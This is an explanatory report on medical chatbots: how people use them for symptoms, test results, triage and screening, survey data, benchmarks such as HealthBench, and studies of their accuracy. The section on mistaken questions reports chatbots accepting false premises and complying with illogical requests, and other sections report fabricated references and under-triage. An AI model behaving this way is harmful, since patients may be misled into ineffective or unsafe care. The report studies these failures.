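# Medical chatbots for checking symptoms, explaining test results and screening for neuropsychiatric disorders

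## What are medical chatbots, and who uses them for what?

A medical chatbot is a conversational agent (software that exchanges text or speech with a person over several turns) that people use for health questions. Most of the widely used ones now run on a large language model (LLM), which has learned from very large amounts of text and generates replies word by word. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot are all LLM chatbots. Their makers did not design them specifically for medicine, but health is among the subjects people most often ask them about, and in 2026 several technology companies launched versions only for health questions.

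### Five jobs

People most often use medical chatbots to learn about an illness. For example, a woman just diagnosed with sleep apnoea might ask what the condition is and how doctors treat it. The chatbot can answer without her medical history, and its answer can be right or wrong in much the same way as an encyclopaedia entry.

Explaining a test result is a narrower task than checking symptoms, but often a harder one. *How to use AI safely for your own healthcare* (Tanatarova, 2026) gives the example of a person who wants to know what "high ferritin" means. It is easy to define ferritin, a protein that stores iron. But its level also rises with inflammation and liver disease, so what the result means for this person depends on the rest of their medical record, which the chatbot may not have.

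People also ask how urgently they need care. Deciding this is called triage, and the resulting course of action, from self-care to calling an ambulance, is called the disposition. For *CARE-BENCH*, Hua, Na and Ayubcha (2026) asked ChatGPT-5.5 in May 2026, "I feel dizzy. What should I do?" The reply first advised sitting or lying down, then gave a long list of signs that call for an ambulance, followed by common causes such as dehydration and a few questions. Hua and colleagues argue that asking those questions was the right next step. Dizziness with weakness on one side of the body would be an emergency, while self-care would be enough if the person had skipped a meal and recovered quickly.

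In the fourth job, the chatbot interviews a patient for a clinician. The prototype in *MICA* (2024), meant for remote consultations with sports patients, asks the patient a set of questions and sends the doctor a summary of the answers. The main reader is a professional, who can check the summary with the patient.

Screening for a neuropsychiatric disorder, such as depression, dementia or autism, means looking for signs of it to decide who needs a full assessment. Screening does not diagnose the disorder. A chatbot that screens for depression might go through the PHQ-9, a nine-item questionnaire that asks people how often in the past two weeks they have had symptoms such as feeling down or losing interest in things. Each answer scores 0 to 3, and clinicians commonly follow up a total of 10 or more.

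### From scripts to language models

Programs of this kind go back to the 1960s. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT published ELIZA, which picked out keywords in a typed sentence and turned them into a stock reply like a psychotherapist's. The program contained no medical knowledge. In the same year Warner Slack and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin described a computer that took medical histories by showing patients questions on a screen and using each answer to choose the next question.

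Symptom checkers brought the idea to the general public in the 2000s and 2010s, first as websites and then as phone apps. They ask about symptoms and return possible causes, advice on where to seek care, or both. The user mostly picks answers from menus, and the program computes its result from rules or probabilities its makers supplied. Hua and colleagues trace the audits of these tools to a 2015 study by Semigran and colleagues, which used standard patient descriptions to check the tools' advice on where to seek care. Later audits found that the tools' weaknesses persisted.

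Some systems allowed more freedom than a menu but less than open conversation. *MICA*, for example, followed dialogues written in advance and used LUIS, a Microsoft language service, to match each typed sentence to one of the expected meanings.

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. With an LLM, users can describe a problem in their own words, paste in a laboratory report and change the subject halfway through. The reply is also free text, which makes it harder to grade than the single triage recommendation an older symptom checker typically returns. The answer about dizziness, for example, mixed self-care advice, an emergency warning and a request for information.

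### General chatbots, health products and clinics' own tools

Most health conversations take place in general chatbots, which people also use for things like recipes and homework. A newer kind of product adds health features to a general chatbot. On 7 January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a separate space inside ChatGPT where users could connect medical records and apps such as Apple Health. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026), it was first available to a small group of users, with a waiting list for everyone else; people in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom could not join, and users could connect medical records only in the United States. The company described the product as "not intended for diagnosis or treatment".

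On 23 July OpenAI opened it to adults across the United States and, as EMARKETER's *OpenAI’s broader ‘Health in ChatGPT’ rollout tests consumer trust in AI* reports, renamed it Health in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that people with access had held more than 70% of their health conversations outside the separate space. Users can now let any ChatGPT conversation use their connected records.

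Clinics and insurers supply tools of their own. *Conversational Medical AI* (2024) covers Mo, a medical chat that the French health insurer Alan offered to its members, with a general practitioner assigned to review each conversation. The difference from a general chatbot lies mainly in who answers for the result: someone at Alan reads what Mo wrote, and nobody at OpenAI routinely does the same for a question about a rash. (OpenAI also sells a product called ChatGPT for Healthcare. Despite the name, it is for the staff of health organisations and is not the consumer product.)

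### Who asks, and about what

Two independent polls in 2026 found that about a third of American adults use chatbots for health. KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, surveyed 1,343 adults between 24 February and 2 March, and 32% said they had sought information or advice about their physical or mental health from an AI tool or chatbot in the past year. Far more had asked a health professional (80%) or used a search engine (68%), though search engines now often put an AI-written summary above their results, so some people get a chatbot's answer without looking for one.

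The Pew Research Center surveyed 3,488 adults from 22 to 28 June and asked whether they "ever" use chatbots for any of eight health reasons. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports that 34% said they do. Both organisations also asked about particular uses, and three of their items correspond roughly to jobs described above.

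| Use | KFF: physical health, past year | Kikuchi and colleagues: ever |
|---|---|---|
| Symptoms (KFF's item includes general information about conditions) | 27% | 25% |
| Lab results (KFF's item includes other tests and diagnoses) | 19% | 20% |
| Deciding whether to see a doctor | 16% | 15% |

*Shares of all US adults.*

Survey results depend on the wording of the question more than these matching figures suggest. When Pew asked in October 2025 who gets health information from chatbots "at least sometimes", only about two in ten said they did, according to The Star's *Why many Americans are turning to AI for health advice* (2026). The best sign of growth comes from a question about monthly use. In 2024, KFF found that 17% of adults used chatbots for health information at least once a month. In a 2026 poll, the share was 29%, according to Fierce Healthcare's *3 in 10 adults turn to AI or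 social media*.

KFF also asked users for their reasons, and 65% said a "major reason" was wanting quick information. For 41% of users, or about one American adult in eight, a major reason was looking something up before deciding whether to see a provider. For 28%, it was that test results had arrived before they could discuss them with anyone. About one in five cited the cost of care, and about as many cited the lack of a regular provider or an appointment. Of all users, 41% had uploaded personal medical information such as test results or doctors' notes. Of those who had asked about physical health, 58% later followed up with a doctor. These percentages are based on 458 people and have a margin of error of six points.

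In October 2026, Pew published a second report from its June survey, covering the use of AI by doctors and insurers. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) found that 60% of adults were uncomfortable with AI in their own care for tasks like diagnosis and treatment, while 30% were comfortable. Many people may not know when AI is used in their care. In the detailed results (Pew Research Center, 2026), 16% said a provider had used it in their care and 46% were not sure. Surveys are therefore a poor guide to how many patients have encountered a clinic's interviewing or screening tool.

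The companies' figures are much larger because they count people worldwide. In January 2026, OpenAI reported that over 230 million people a week asked ChatGPT questions about health and wellness; by July the number was over 300 million. Advisory Board's *How much can you trust an AI chatbot for triage?* puts the company's daily figure at over 40 million. More than 5% of ChatGPT messages concern health care, according to Axios' *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care* (2026), and seven in ten health conversations happen outside clinic hours.

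All these numbers describe ChatGPT as a whole, not ChatGPT Health, which in January was open only to a small first group of users. OpenAI's two launch announcements give no user number for ChatGPT Health. Press reports have confused the figures. For example, eWeek's *OpenAI Makes ChatGPT Health Available to US Adults on Web and iOS* reported 300 million people as 300 million questions. It also dated the earlier figure of 230 million to the product's "early testing period", wrongly implying that the figure came from the testers.

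Conversation logs record what people type, so they don't depend on memory as surveys do. In *How people use Copilot for Health* (2026), Costa-Gomes, Tolmachev and colleagues at Microsoft, which makes Copilot, used an LLM to sort more than 500,000 health conversations from January 2026 into twelve categories. They checked the LLM's labels against those of human experts. General information was the largest category, and nearly one conversation in five dealt with the user's personal symptoms or conditions. Questions about symptoms and emotional health became more frequent in the evening and at night. Axios' *Phones fuel more personal AI prompts* (2026) reports that people on phones were far more likely than people at computers to ask about a specific symptom of their own or of a relative.

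There is less evidence from outside rich countries. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, paid 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to donate their complete ChatGPT histories, which ran from December 2022 to February 2026. The share of conversations about health ranged from 5.4% in Pakistan to 11.6% in Brazil. General information was again the most common use, making up 28% to 49% of health conversations depending on the country. Questions about symptoms and about managing a condition together made up roughly a third. In Nigeria, 11% of women's conversations about health concerned a dependent, compared with 1% of men's. There was no such gap in India. The donors came from a crowdsourcing website and are not representative of their countries.

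### How researchers score the answers

Researchers usually test a chatbot on vignettes, which are written descriptions of invented or adapted patients. They score its answers against a reference standard, which may be the verdict of a panel of doctors or a diagnosis that later tests confirmed. If the standard is poor, the score means less. In *CARE-BENCH*, for instance, an LLM drafted the reference answers from real medical dialogues and consultations, and a doctoral student in public health and a medical trainee reviewed the cases that needed a human check.

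A chatbot asked to name the cause of symptoms produces a differential diagnosis, a ranked list of conditions that could explain them. Top-k accuracy is the share of cases in which the right diagnosis is among the first k on the list. If a dizzy patient is dehydrated and the chatbot ranked dehydration second, the case counts as correct for top-3 accuracy but not for top-1.

Screening gives a yes-or-no result, so it needs other measures. Suppose a chatbot screens 1,000 people, 100 of whom have depression according to the reference standard.

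| | Has depression | Does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot flags | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| Chatbot clears | 20 | 810 | 830 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the test flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom the test clears, here 810 of 900, or 90%. Even with these fairly high figures, fewer than half of the 170 people flagged have depression. That share depends on how common depression is among the people tested.

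The same table works for triage if "needs emergency care" replaces "has depression". The 20 people in the lower left cell are then under-triaged, meaning the advice they get is less urgent than the reference answer, and the 90 in the upper right are over-triaged. The two errors trade off against each other. A chatbot that sent everyone to hospital would have a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of zero.

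Many tests produce a score and flag people who score above a chosen cut-off. The AUC (area under the curve) describes how well a test performs without depending on a particular cut-off. It is the probability that a random person with the condition scores higher than a random person without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. If two people with depression score 14 and 8, and two people without it score 10 and 3, there are four ways to pair someone who has depression with someone who doesn't. The person with depression scores higher in three of those pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. A clinic still has to choose a cut-off before it can know how many patients it will miss.

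### Three levels of evidence

Very different kinds of study can produce the same measures. In the simplest kind, researchers test the model alone by giving it vignettes or exam questions and grading its answers. The 2026 triage test of ChatGPT Health did this with 60 scenarios in 16 variants each, and Advisory Board reports that the product under-triaged 51.6% of the emergencies. Such a test measures how the model handles information that someone has already selected and written down clearly.

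Real users decide what to tell a chatbot. They may leave out an important symptom, or misread or ignore the reply, so a second level of study observes people using the model. *SymptomAI* (2026), for example, had participants describe their own symptoms, and its randomised comparison was between an organised interview led by the chatbot and a conversation led by the user. Diagnoses can get better or worse in such a comparison even if the model's medical knowledge stays the same, because the model receives different information.

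The third level is patients in care, where the chatbot is part of a working health service. The study of Mo was at this level, with real members of Alan. Its doctors rated the chatbot's questions, recommendations and accuracy, but good ratings do not establish that patients recover sooner or that no emergencies are missed. Only studies that follow patients afterwards can measure those outcomes.

Evidence at the higher levels also goes out of date sooner. Researchers can rerun a set of vignettes on a new model within days, whereas a trial with patients may take a year or more to run and publish. By July 2026, ChatGPT was giving free users GPT-5.5 Instant and paying users GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model existed when Alan's doctors rated Mo in 2024. A result is therefore of little use unless it is reported with the model's name and the test date.

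## How reliable is the information chatbots give about illnesses?

Recent chatbots give mostly accurate information about well-studied illnesses, but they often leave out things a patient should know. They do worse on subjects where misinformation is common, such as diet and unproven treatments, and when the question contains a mistake. Most of the evidence comes from tests without real users.

### How a chatbot produces an answer

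For each word of its reply, an LLM calculates how likely each possible word is to come next, given the question and the reply so far, and picks one of the more likely ones. It learned these likelihoods from its training text, which includes medical journals and hospital websites but also forums and social media. Thousands of those texts explain that uric acid crystals cause gout, so the model reliably gives that answer when someone asks what causes it.

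The same process can produce invented facts, which researchers call hallucinations. The details of a particular journal article may appear only a few times in the training text, or not at all. When a user asks for a reference, the model can still write one in the right format, with plausible authors and a real journal. *High Rates of Fabricated and Inaccurate References in ChatGPT-Generated Medical Content* (2023) reported that 47% of the references from ChatGPT-3.5 were fabricated, and 93% were either fabricated or inaccurate.

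Newer models still fabricate references. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information* found fabrication rates of 18% to 50% for ChatGPT-5.2 and 10% to 58% for DeepSeek-V3.2. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no specific references for 70% of the questions, which avoids fabrication but leaves readers without sources to check.

Chatbots can also give outdated guidance because their training text stops at a certain date, and much of it is older than that. Advice that doctors have dropped may appear in that text more often than the advice that replaced it.

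### What retrieval adds

Many chatbots now search for sources before they answer, a method called retrieval. Software turns the question into a search, fetches pages and adds passages from them to the model's input. The model then writes an answer with links to the pages. Retrieval can supply guidance newer than the text the model was trained on. In *Artificial intelligence–powered chatbots for oral anticancer drug patient information*, Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Gemini gave highly accurate but only moderately complete answers about both recently approved and commonly prescribed cancer drugs.

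The links to sources in AI answers are less helpful than they look. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues studied Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that Gemini writes above search results, in *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026). They sent Google 3,611 health questions in September 2026 and got an Overview for 96% of them. The Overviews cited only 44% of the pages that ranked in Google's ordinary top five. They relied more on commercial publishers such as WebMD and Healthline, and less on academic and government sites.

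The researchers then used a classifier, a model trained to compare statements with sources, to check whether the cited pages supported the text. After correcting for the classifier's errors, they estimated that 57% of the cited statements were supported. Of all statements, 21% were factual claims with no citation. In one case, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head, and the Overview's answer included an instruction to keep the child awake that was not in any of the cited pages.

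Agnoli and colleagues found no relationship between how well an Overview's sources supported it and how accurate it was. An answer can be right even if the linked source doesn't support it, or can match its sources and still leave out something important. Overviews also lacked citations more often on high-risk questions (17.6%) than on low-risk ones (6.4%).

Retrieval also does not help when the source is false. In 2024 researchers invented an eye condition, "bixonimania", and put fake studies of it online. One of the papers stated that it was made up. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is a chatbot your doctor?* (2026), chatbots were citing the condition as real within weeks, including to users who described their symptoms.

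### When the question contains a mistake

Someone who asks "Which alternative clinics can successfully treat cancer?" assumes that some of them can. A good answer would challenge that assumption before discussing clinics. But developers train chatbots to be helpful and agreeable, so a chatbot may accept the premise and list clinics.

The Philadelphia Inquirer describes two studies of how chatbots respond to false medical claims and illogical medical requests. In one, published in *The Lancet* in January 2026, the most reliable chatbot accepted more than 10% of fabricated claims as true, and the least reliable accepted more than half. The other, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in October 2025, tested illogical requests, such as asking for a leaflet that warns people against a brand-name drug and recommends the same drug under its generic name. Models initially complied with up to 100%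 of these requests. Companies have since updated many of the models, so these rates may not apply to current ones.

### The five-chatbot study

In April 2026 many news outlets reported that popular chatbots give "problematic" answers to half of medical questions. They were covering a paper in *BMJ Open*, *Generative artificial intelligence-driven chatbots and medical misinformation*. In February 2025, Tiller, Marcon and colleagues (2026) asked each of five chatbots 50 questions, ten each on cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance.

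*AI chatbots fail medical misinformation test, returning inaccurate and fabricated advice* (Hedrih, 2026) lists the versions as Gemini 2.0, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3 (for Meta AI), Grok 2 and ChatGPT 3.5. The ChatGPT version is surprising because OpenAI had replaced GPT-3.5 in the free version of ChatGPT in July 2024. Either way, all five are well behind current models.

Two experts on each topic rated the 250 answers as non-problematic, somewhat problematic or highly problematic. BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* defines a problematic answer as one that could plausibly lead a lay person to ineffective treatment or harm if they followed it without professional guidance. The experts judged 30% of the answers somewhat problematic and 19.6% highly problematic.

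The experts rated 32% of the answers to open questions highly problematic, compared with 7% for closed questions, according to ScienceAlert. Open questions, such as "Which supplements are best for overall health?", usually called for a list, while closed questions, such as "Does 5G cause cancer?", often had one correct answer. The chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer, where about a quarter of the answers were still problematic, and worst on nutrition and athletic performance.

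Overall, the differences between chatbots were no larger than chance could explain (p = 0.566). Gemini gave the fewest highly problematic answers, and Grok gave somewhat more than expected (p = 0.038). ScienceAlert reports that 58% of Grok's answers were problematic to any degree, compared with 52% for ChatGPT and 50% for Meta AI. BMJ Group's press release describes the same 58% as *highly* problematic, which is almost certainly a mistake, because Grok alone would then have produced 29 of the 49 highly problematic answers, a much bigger gap than the paper's borderline result suggests.

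Tiller and colleagues also asked each chatbot for lists of scientific sources, and none produced a fully accurate list. Nearly all the answers sounded confident. Meta AI refused to answer two questions, about anabolic steroids and alternative cancer treatments, and the other chatbots refused none.

The researchers wrote their questions to push the chatbots towards misinformation or bad advice, and they acknowledge that this may have overstated the problem. The 19.6% is therefore not the share of everyday health answers that are dangerous, though Carsten Eickhoff, who wrote the ScienceAlert article, points out that real users don't word their questions carefully. The study did not include neutral questions on the same topics for comparison, so it cannot show how much the wording raised the rate.

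Draelos and colleagues, whose study the rosacea paper summarises, tested chatbots on questions in which patients sought medical advice. The share of unsafe answers ranged from 5% for Claude to 13% for GPT-4o and Llama. These rates are lower than 19.6%, but the two studies rated answers differently.

### Newer models on ordinary questions

Smaller studies have since tested newer models on single conditions. *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information*, published in November 2026, tested ChatGPT 5.5, Copilot, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Perplexity with the same 11 questions about a wrist injury. Eight of the 44 answers contained inaccurate or misleading information, four from Copilot and four from Gemini, but none was potentially harmful. Because each chatbot answered only 11 questions, the results are weak evidence that one product is better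 than another.

Omissions may now be a bigger problem than false statements in chatbots' answers. *Performance evaluation of large language models in bladder cancer patient education Q&A* scored 100 answers from five models against clinical guidelines, on a scale from 0 to 3. GPT-5.5 averaged 2.63 and Gemini 1.49. No answer contradicted the guidelines or gave harmful advice, but Gemini and Kimi, a Chinese model, more often left out key information. Readers are unlikely to notice a missing warning, because nothing in the answer looks wrong.

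Diet questions are riskier than they seem. *Safety, accuracy, empathy, reliability, and readability of large language model chatbot responses* collected 290 answers about vegetarian and vegan diets from five chatbots, and all five gave some potentially harmful content. Advice that suits a healthy adult can be wrong for someone who is pregnant or has a nutrient deficiency, so a chatbot has to recognise when such conditions might matter.

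In OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), physicians wrote answers to representative health conversations, with unlimited time and internet access but no AI. A separate panel rated answers from GPT-5.5 Instant, the free model at the time, higher than the physicians' answers. OpenAI also reports that the share of ChatGPT's health answers with at least one flagged factual problem fell by 71% in two months. This is a relative fall, so it doesn't show how many answers still contain an error.

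### HealthBench and rubric scoring

A label such as "somewhat problematic" depends heavily on the rater's judgement. HealthBench, a test that OpenAI released in 2025, splits that judgement into many smaller ones. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), it contains 5,000 health conversations, and 262 physicians from 60 countries helped develop it. For each conversation, physicians wrote a rubric listing what a good answer should contain or avoid. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports about 48,000 criteria in total. An LLM, GPT-4.1, judges which criteria each answer meets.

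Here is an invented example. A user writes, "My father has gout. Can he cure it by changing his diet?"

| Criterion | Points | Does the answer meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Explains that uric acid crystals cause gout | +6 | Yes |
| Explains that diet alone rarely controls gout and that medicines can lower uric acid | +8 | Yes |
| Advises urgent care for a hot, swollen joint with fever | +6 | No |
| Tells him to stop prescribed medicines without asking a doctor | −7 | Yes |

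The answer earns 6 + 8 − 7 = 7 of a possible 20 points, or 35%. Without the dangerous advice about medicines, it would have scored 70%. The benchmark score is the average over all conversations.

Agnoli and colleagues graded Google's AI Overviews in this way, and the Overviews received 38.2% of the available points. They scored higher on accuracy (54.2%) than on completeness (21.6%), as might be expected of summaries averaging 283 words. Some rubrics named a specific inaccurate or harmful claim to avoid, and 22.2% of the Overviews graded on those rubrics contained such a claim.

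In 2026 OpenAI added HealthBench Professional, a harder test built around clinicians' tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives these scores from September 2026, adjusted for length because a long answer has more chances to meet criteria:

| Model | HealthBench Professional |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 60.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 58.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 56.4% |
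| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 52.1% |

The top figure is provisional. OpenAI revised Astra's HealthBench results on 22 September because of a misconfiguration, according to the change log of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). OpenAI also built the benchmark and tested the Claude models itself.

The score is a poor guide to how often a chatbot makes mistakes on everyday questions. About a third of the conversations came from physicians who were trying to expose weaknesses in the models, and OpenAI deliberately over-represented the hardest ones. A score of 60% also does not mean that 60% of the answers are right. Becker's Physician Leadership's *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks* reports that in April 2026 physicians' answers scored 43.7, even with unlimited time and internet access.

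An average score can also hide rare but serious failures, and someone who asks a question only once could get one of the bad answers. On the original HealthBench, models' worst-case performance was about a third lower than their average, according to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain*.

The grading also has weaknesses. GPT-4.1 agrees with physicians about as well as they agree with each other, but physicians often disagree. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) left 81.8% of the variation in their verdicts unexplained. Scores from different graders are also not comparable, because changing the grader changes the result. In *MeditronFO* (2026), one model scored 6.4 points lower on part of HealthBench with a different grader than OpenAI had reported using GPT-4.1.

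*Are We Grading Properly?* (2026) used an LLM to look for faults in the rubrics of HealthBench Professional, and the LLM flagged 29.6% of the criteria for combining several points. The second criterion in the gout example has this fault. If an answer explained the limits of diet but didn't mention medicines, the grader would have to give it all 8 points or none. *GAPS* (2025) argues that HealthBench has no formal link between its criteria and clinical guidelines, so a high score shows agreement with the physicians who wrote the rubric, but not necessarily with the best evidence.

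### Reading level and language

Accurate answers are often hard to read. In the five-chatbot study, all the chatbots wrote at a college level. Researchers usually measure readability with formulas such as the Flesch–Kincaid grade, which uses sentence and word length to estimate how many years of US schooling a reader needs. In the wrist study, where the target was grade 6, ChatGPT 5.5 wrote at about grade 8, and Copilot and Gemini at about grade 11. Answers about bladder cancer scored above grade 13 for GPT-5.5 and nearly 22 for DeepSeek.

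These formulas are crude. "Chemotherapy" counts as a difficult word because it has five syllables, although most cancer patients know it. A short sentence full of unexplained abbreviations can score well.

We have less evidence about chatbots' answers in languages other than English. Agnoli and colleagues tested only questions in English, with Google's settings fixed to the United States. HealthBench covers 49 languages, but its overall score combines them, so a model could score well and still give poor answers in a language that appears in few of the conversations.

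## Can chatbots explain test results to patients?

Chatbots are good at putting a medical report into plainer words, and in an experiment with 553 people, the plainer version helped readers answer questions about the report. Explaining what a result means for a particular patient is much harder, because much of the necessary information isn't in the report. Most studies have asked people whether an explanation was helpful, and few have tested whether they understood it.

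### Results often arrive before anyone explains them

Patients in the United States now see most test results almost immediately. In 2014 the Department of Health and Human Services gave them direct access to their laboratory results. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 and the rules that followed it require health organisations to release results and clinical notes without delay. A hospital can withhold a result if releasing it would endanger someone's life or physical safety, but it can't make all its patients wait until a doctor has looked at their results. Most people read their results in a patient portal, a website or app where a clinic or hospital shares its records.

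KFF Health News' *An AI Assistant Can Interpret Those Lab Results for You* cites a 2023 study in which 96% of the patients surveyed wanted to see their records immediately, even if their provider had not reviewed them. But patient portals typically show lab results in the same kind of table that clinicians use. *Quality of Answers of Generative Large Language Models vs Peer Patients* (He, Bhasuran and colleagues, 2024) describes interviews with 93 patients. Nearly two-thirds had received no explanation of their results, and almost half had searched online for one.

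A 2026 study in *JAMA Network Open* used answers from 4,982 adults in a 2024 national survey to examine how well people understand results released this way. According to 2 Minute Medicine's *Many patients using patient portals may not fully understand results*, 68.6% of the adults surveyed had viewed results before hearing from a clinician, and 6.6% said they understood their results poorly. Poor understanding was half as common among people whose clinicians communicated well with them, and 37% less common among people with better digital skills.

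The 6.6% figure is probably too low because people rated their own understanding, so someone who confidently misread a result would count as having understood it.

Explanations can also affect whether patients follow up on abnormal results. In a study cited by He and colleagues, conducted before LLM chatbots were common, software automatically interpreted these results for patients. Among those who received an interpretation, 71% followed up, compared with 49% of those who received only the numbers.

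### Why a flagged result may mean nothing

A laboratory report lists a reference range beside each value and flags values outside it. The range usually covers the middle 95% of results from healthy people, so 5% of healthy people fall outside it on any one test. If a healthy person has 20 independent tests, the chance of at least one flag is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%.

The real figure is somewhat lower because tests are not fully independent. Haemoglobin and haematocrit, for example, both reflect the amount of red blood cells and tend to rise and fall together. But some limits are not based on the 95% rule. Laboratories set the limit for cholesterol at a level that doctors associate with a higher risk of heart disease, and far more than 5% of apparently healthy adults exceed it.

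Most portals don't show how abnormal a value has to be before it becomes worrying. In an experiment with 1,618 American adults, which He and colleagues also describe, researchers displayed results on a line and added a second marker at a level many doctors would still not find particularly concerning. People who saw this marker judged slightly abnormal liver and kidney results less urgent.

An explanation of even one mildly abnormal value has to cover what the test measures and the range used to judge the result. In *Use of Artificial Intelligence Chatbots in Interpretation of Clinical Chemistry*, D'Urso, Paladini and colleagues (2025) gave a chatbot reports that included one for a 65-year-old man with a creatinine of 1.3 mg/dL. Creatinine is a waste product from muscle that the kidneys remove, so a high level can be a sign of kidney disease. His value was abnormal because the range on his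 report ended at 1.2. The range for men in *Generating Question Prompt Lists From Electronic Health Record Data* (He, Bhasuran and colleagues) ended at 1.3, so it would not have flagged his result.

Suppose this were the man's only abnormal result. A good explanation would need the following information:

| What matters | In this example | Where the information is |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the deviation | 0.1 mg/dL, or about 8%, above the limit | The report |
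| Age and sex | A standard formula estimates his kidney function at about 61, just above the usual cut-off of 60; for a man of 30 with the same creatinine it would be about 76 | Usually the report |
| Trend | A steady 1.3 for five years is less worrying than a rise from 0.9 in six months | Earlier reports |
| Medication | Ibuprofen and some blood pressure drugs can raise creatinine | The medication list, or the patient |
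| Problems with the sample | A large meal of cooked meat, hard exercise or dehydration before the test can also raise it | The patient |
| Next step | Often a repeat test and a urine test for protein, sooner if the value is rising or he feels unwell | All of the above |

A chatbot that receives only the report can fill in the first two rows. It has to ask about the others or say that the answer depends on them. "Your creatinine is high, which can be a sign of kidney disease" is true, but it would frighten the man without telling him whether he has a problem. Connecting a chatbot to his medical records, as Health in ChatGPT allows, could supply the trend and the medication list if the records are complete, but not the fact that he ate steak the night before.

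Other test results can also be misleading. D'Urso and colleagues point out that platelets can clump together in the tube, which makes the count look too low, and that a report may not show whether the patient had fasted before a cholesterol test.

### Asking a chatbot directly, or editing its draft

Patients can paste their test results into a chatbot. KFF Health News describes Judith Miller, a 76-year-old from Milwaukee, whose doctor had said her blood tests were fine overall. The report, however, showed high carbon dioxide and a low anion gap, a figure that laboratories calculate from the salts in the blood. While she waited for the doctor to answer her question, she asked Claude. Its answer contained nothing alarming, and she says it kept her from being anxious. After four weeks and a few messages, her doctor ordered a repeat of the blood work and an extra test that Miller had suggested,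 and both came back normal.

Miller considered the chatbot a success because it helped her organise her questions. A sceptic could point out that the episode ended in more testing for a patient whose doctor had already told her she was fine, and one case can't settle which view is right.

The way a patient asks also affects the answer. OpenNotes, a lab that campaigns for open medical records, tested ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on patients' questions about a clinical note. KFF Health News reports that all three did well, but answered more accurately when the user told them to act as a clinician and asked one question at a time. Few patients would know to do this. Justin Honce, a neuroradiologist in Colorado, says that people without medical training can find it very hard to tell when a chatbot has made a mistake.

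In the other arrangement, a model drafts the explanation and a clinician checks it before the patient sees it. Stanford Health Care built a tool for this into its electronic health records, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The tool explains laboratory, imaging or pathology results in plain language, and the clinician can edit the draft before sending it through the portal. Applied Radiology's *Stanford Tests AI Tool to Help Clinicians Explain Imaging and Lab Results* (2025) summarises the pilot study, which Stanford's researchers published in *JAMA Network Open*.

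In the pilot, 244 primary care clinicians tried the tool at least once, and 93 of them completed a survey. Nearly 85% of those 93 found it easy to use, and 72% thought it improved the quality of their explanations. They estimated that it saved them about 1.1 minutes per task on average, although some found it took slightly longer. Of those surveyed, 83% expected to keep using it, but only 54% thought it was ready for the rest of the health system.

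Clinicians objected mainly to the drafts' accuracy and completeness. Some wanted the drafts to take account of the patient's visit notes. Applied Radiology does not report how many drafts the clinicians edited or how many contained an error, so the pilot is much better evidence that clinicians liked the tool than that its drafts were correct. The 93 who answered the survey may also have been more enthusiastic than the 151 who didn't. The survey did not cover patients' views, which the researchers recommend including in future evaluations.

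The clinician usually has information that the model lacks, such as why they ordered the test and whether the patient has just started a new drug. That makes the second arrangement, in which the clinician reviews a draft, safer as long as they read it carefully. A clinician who has found the last 50 drafts acceptable may not read the next one closely, and careful reading reduces the time the tool saves. This arrangement also doesn't help a patient who opens the portal at night and wants an answer before the clinic opens, unless the clinic has an approved explanation ready to release with the result.

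### Laboratory results

A 2024 paper by He and colleagues cites an early study in which GPT-4 answered 30 questions from physicians about interpreting laboratory results. It answered 46.7% correctly and 23.3% incompletely or partly correctly. The other 30% of its answers were wrong or irrelevant.

He and colleagues used 53 questions from Yahoo! Answers, a website where strangers answered each other's questions. They compared the highest-rated human answers with those of GPT-4 and three smaller models. Five medical experts judged the answers to seven of the questions and rated GPT-4's highest for relevance, correctness, helpfulness and safety. Some of its answers were still inaccurate or ignored the person's medical context. A popular answer from a stranger is also much easier to beat than a doctor's answer.

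D'Urso and colleagues reported far better results. They gave 100 reports from three Italian laboratories to Claude 3 Opus, which Anthropic had released in 2024, and told it only to explain the values, not to diagnose anything. Three senior laboratory physicians reviewed the explanations and found no errors. In a preliminary test on 25 reports, Claude had scored 100%, GPT-4 93.2% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 91.5%.

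The examples in the paper give some reason to doubt the perfect score. The reports for a 65-year-old man and a 30-year-old man both list a glucose of 55 mg/dL, well below the range of 70 to 99. The chatbot called for urgent medical intervention for the older man but told the younger man that none of his values were immediately dangerous. The first 20 values in the two reports are identical, which may be a copying error. In a third example, the chatbot described all but one of an eight-year-old girl's results as normal, including her cholesterol, which the paper lists as 196 mg/dL, above the limit of 170. Either the paper misprints these cases or the reviewers missed mistakes.

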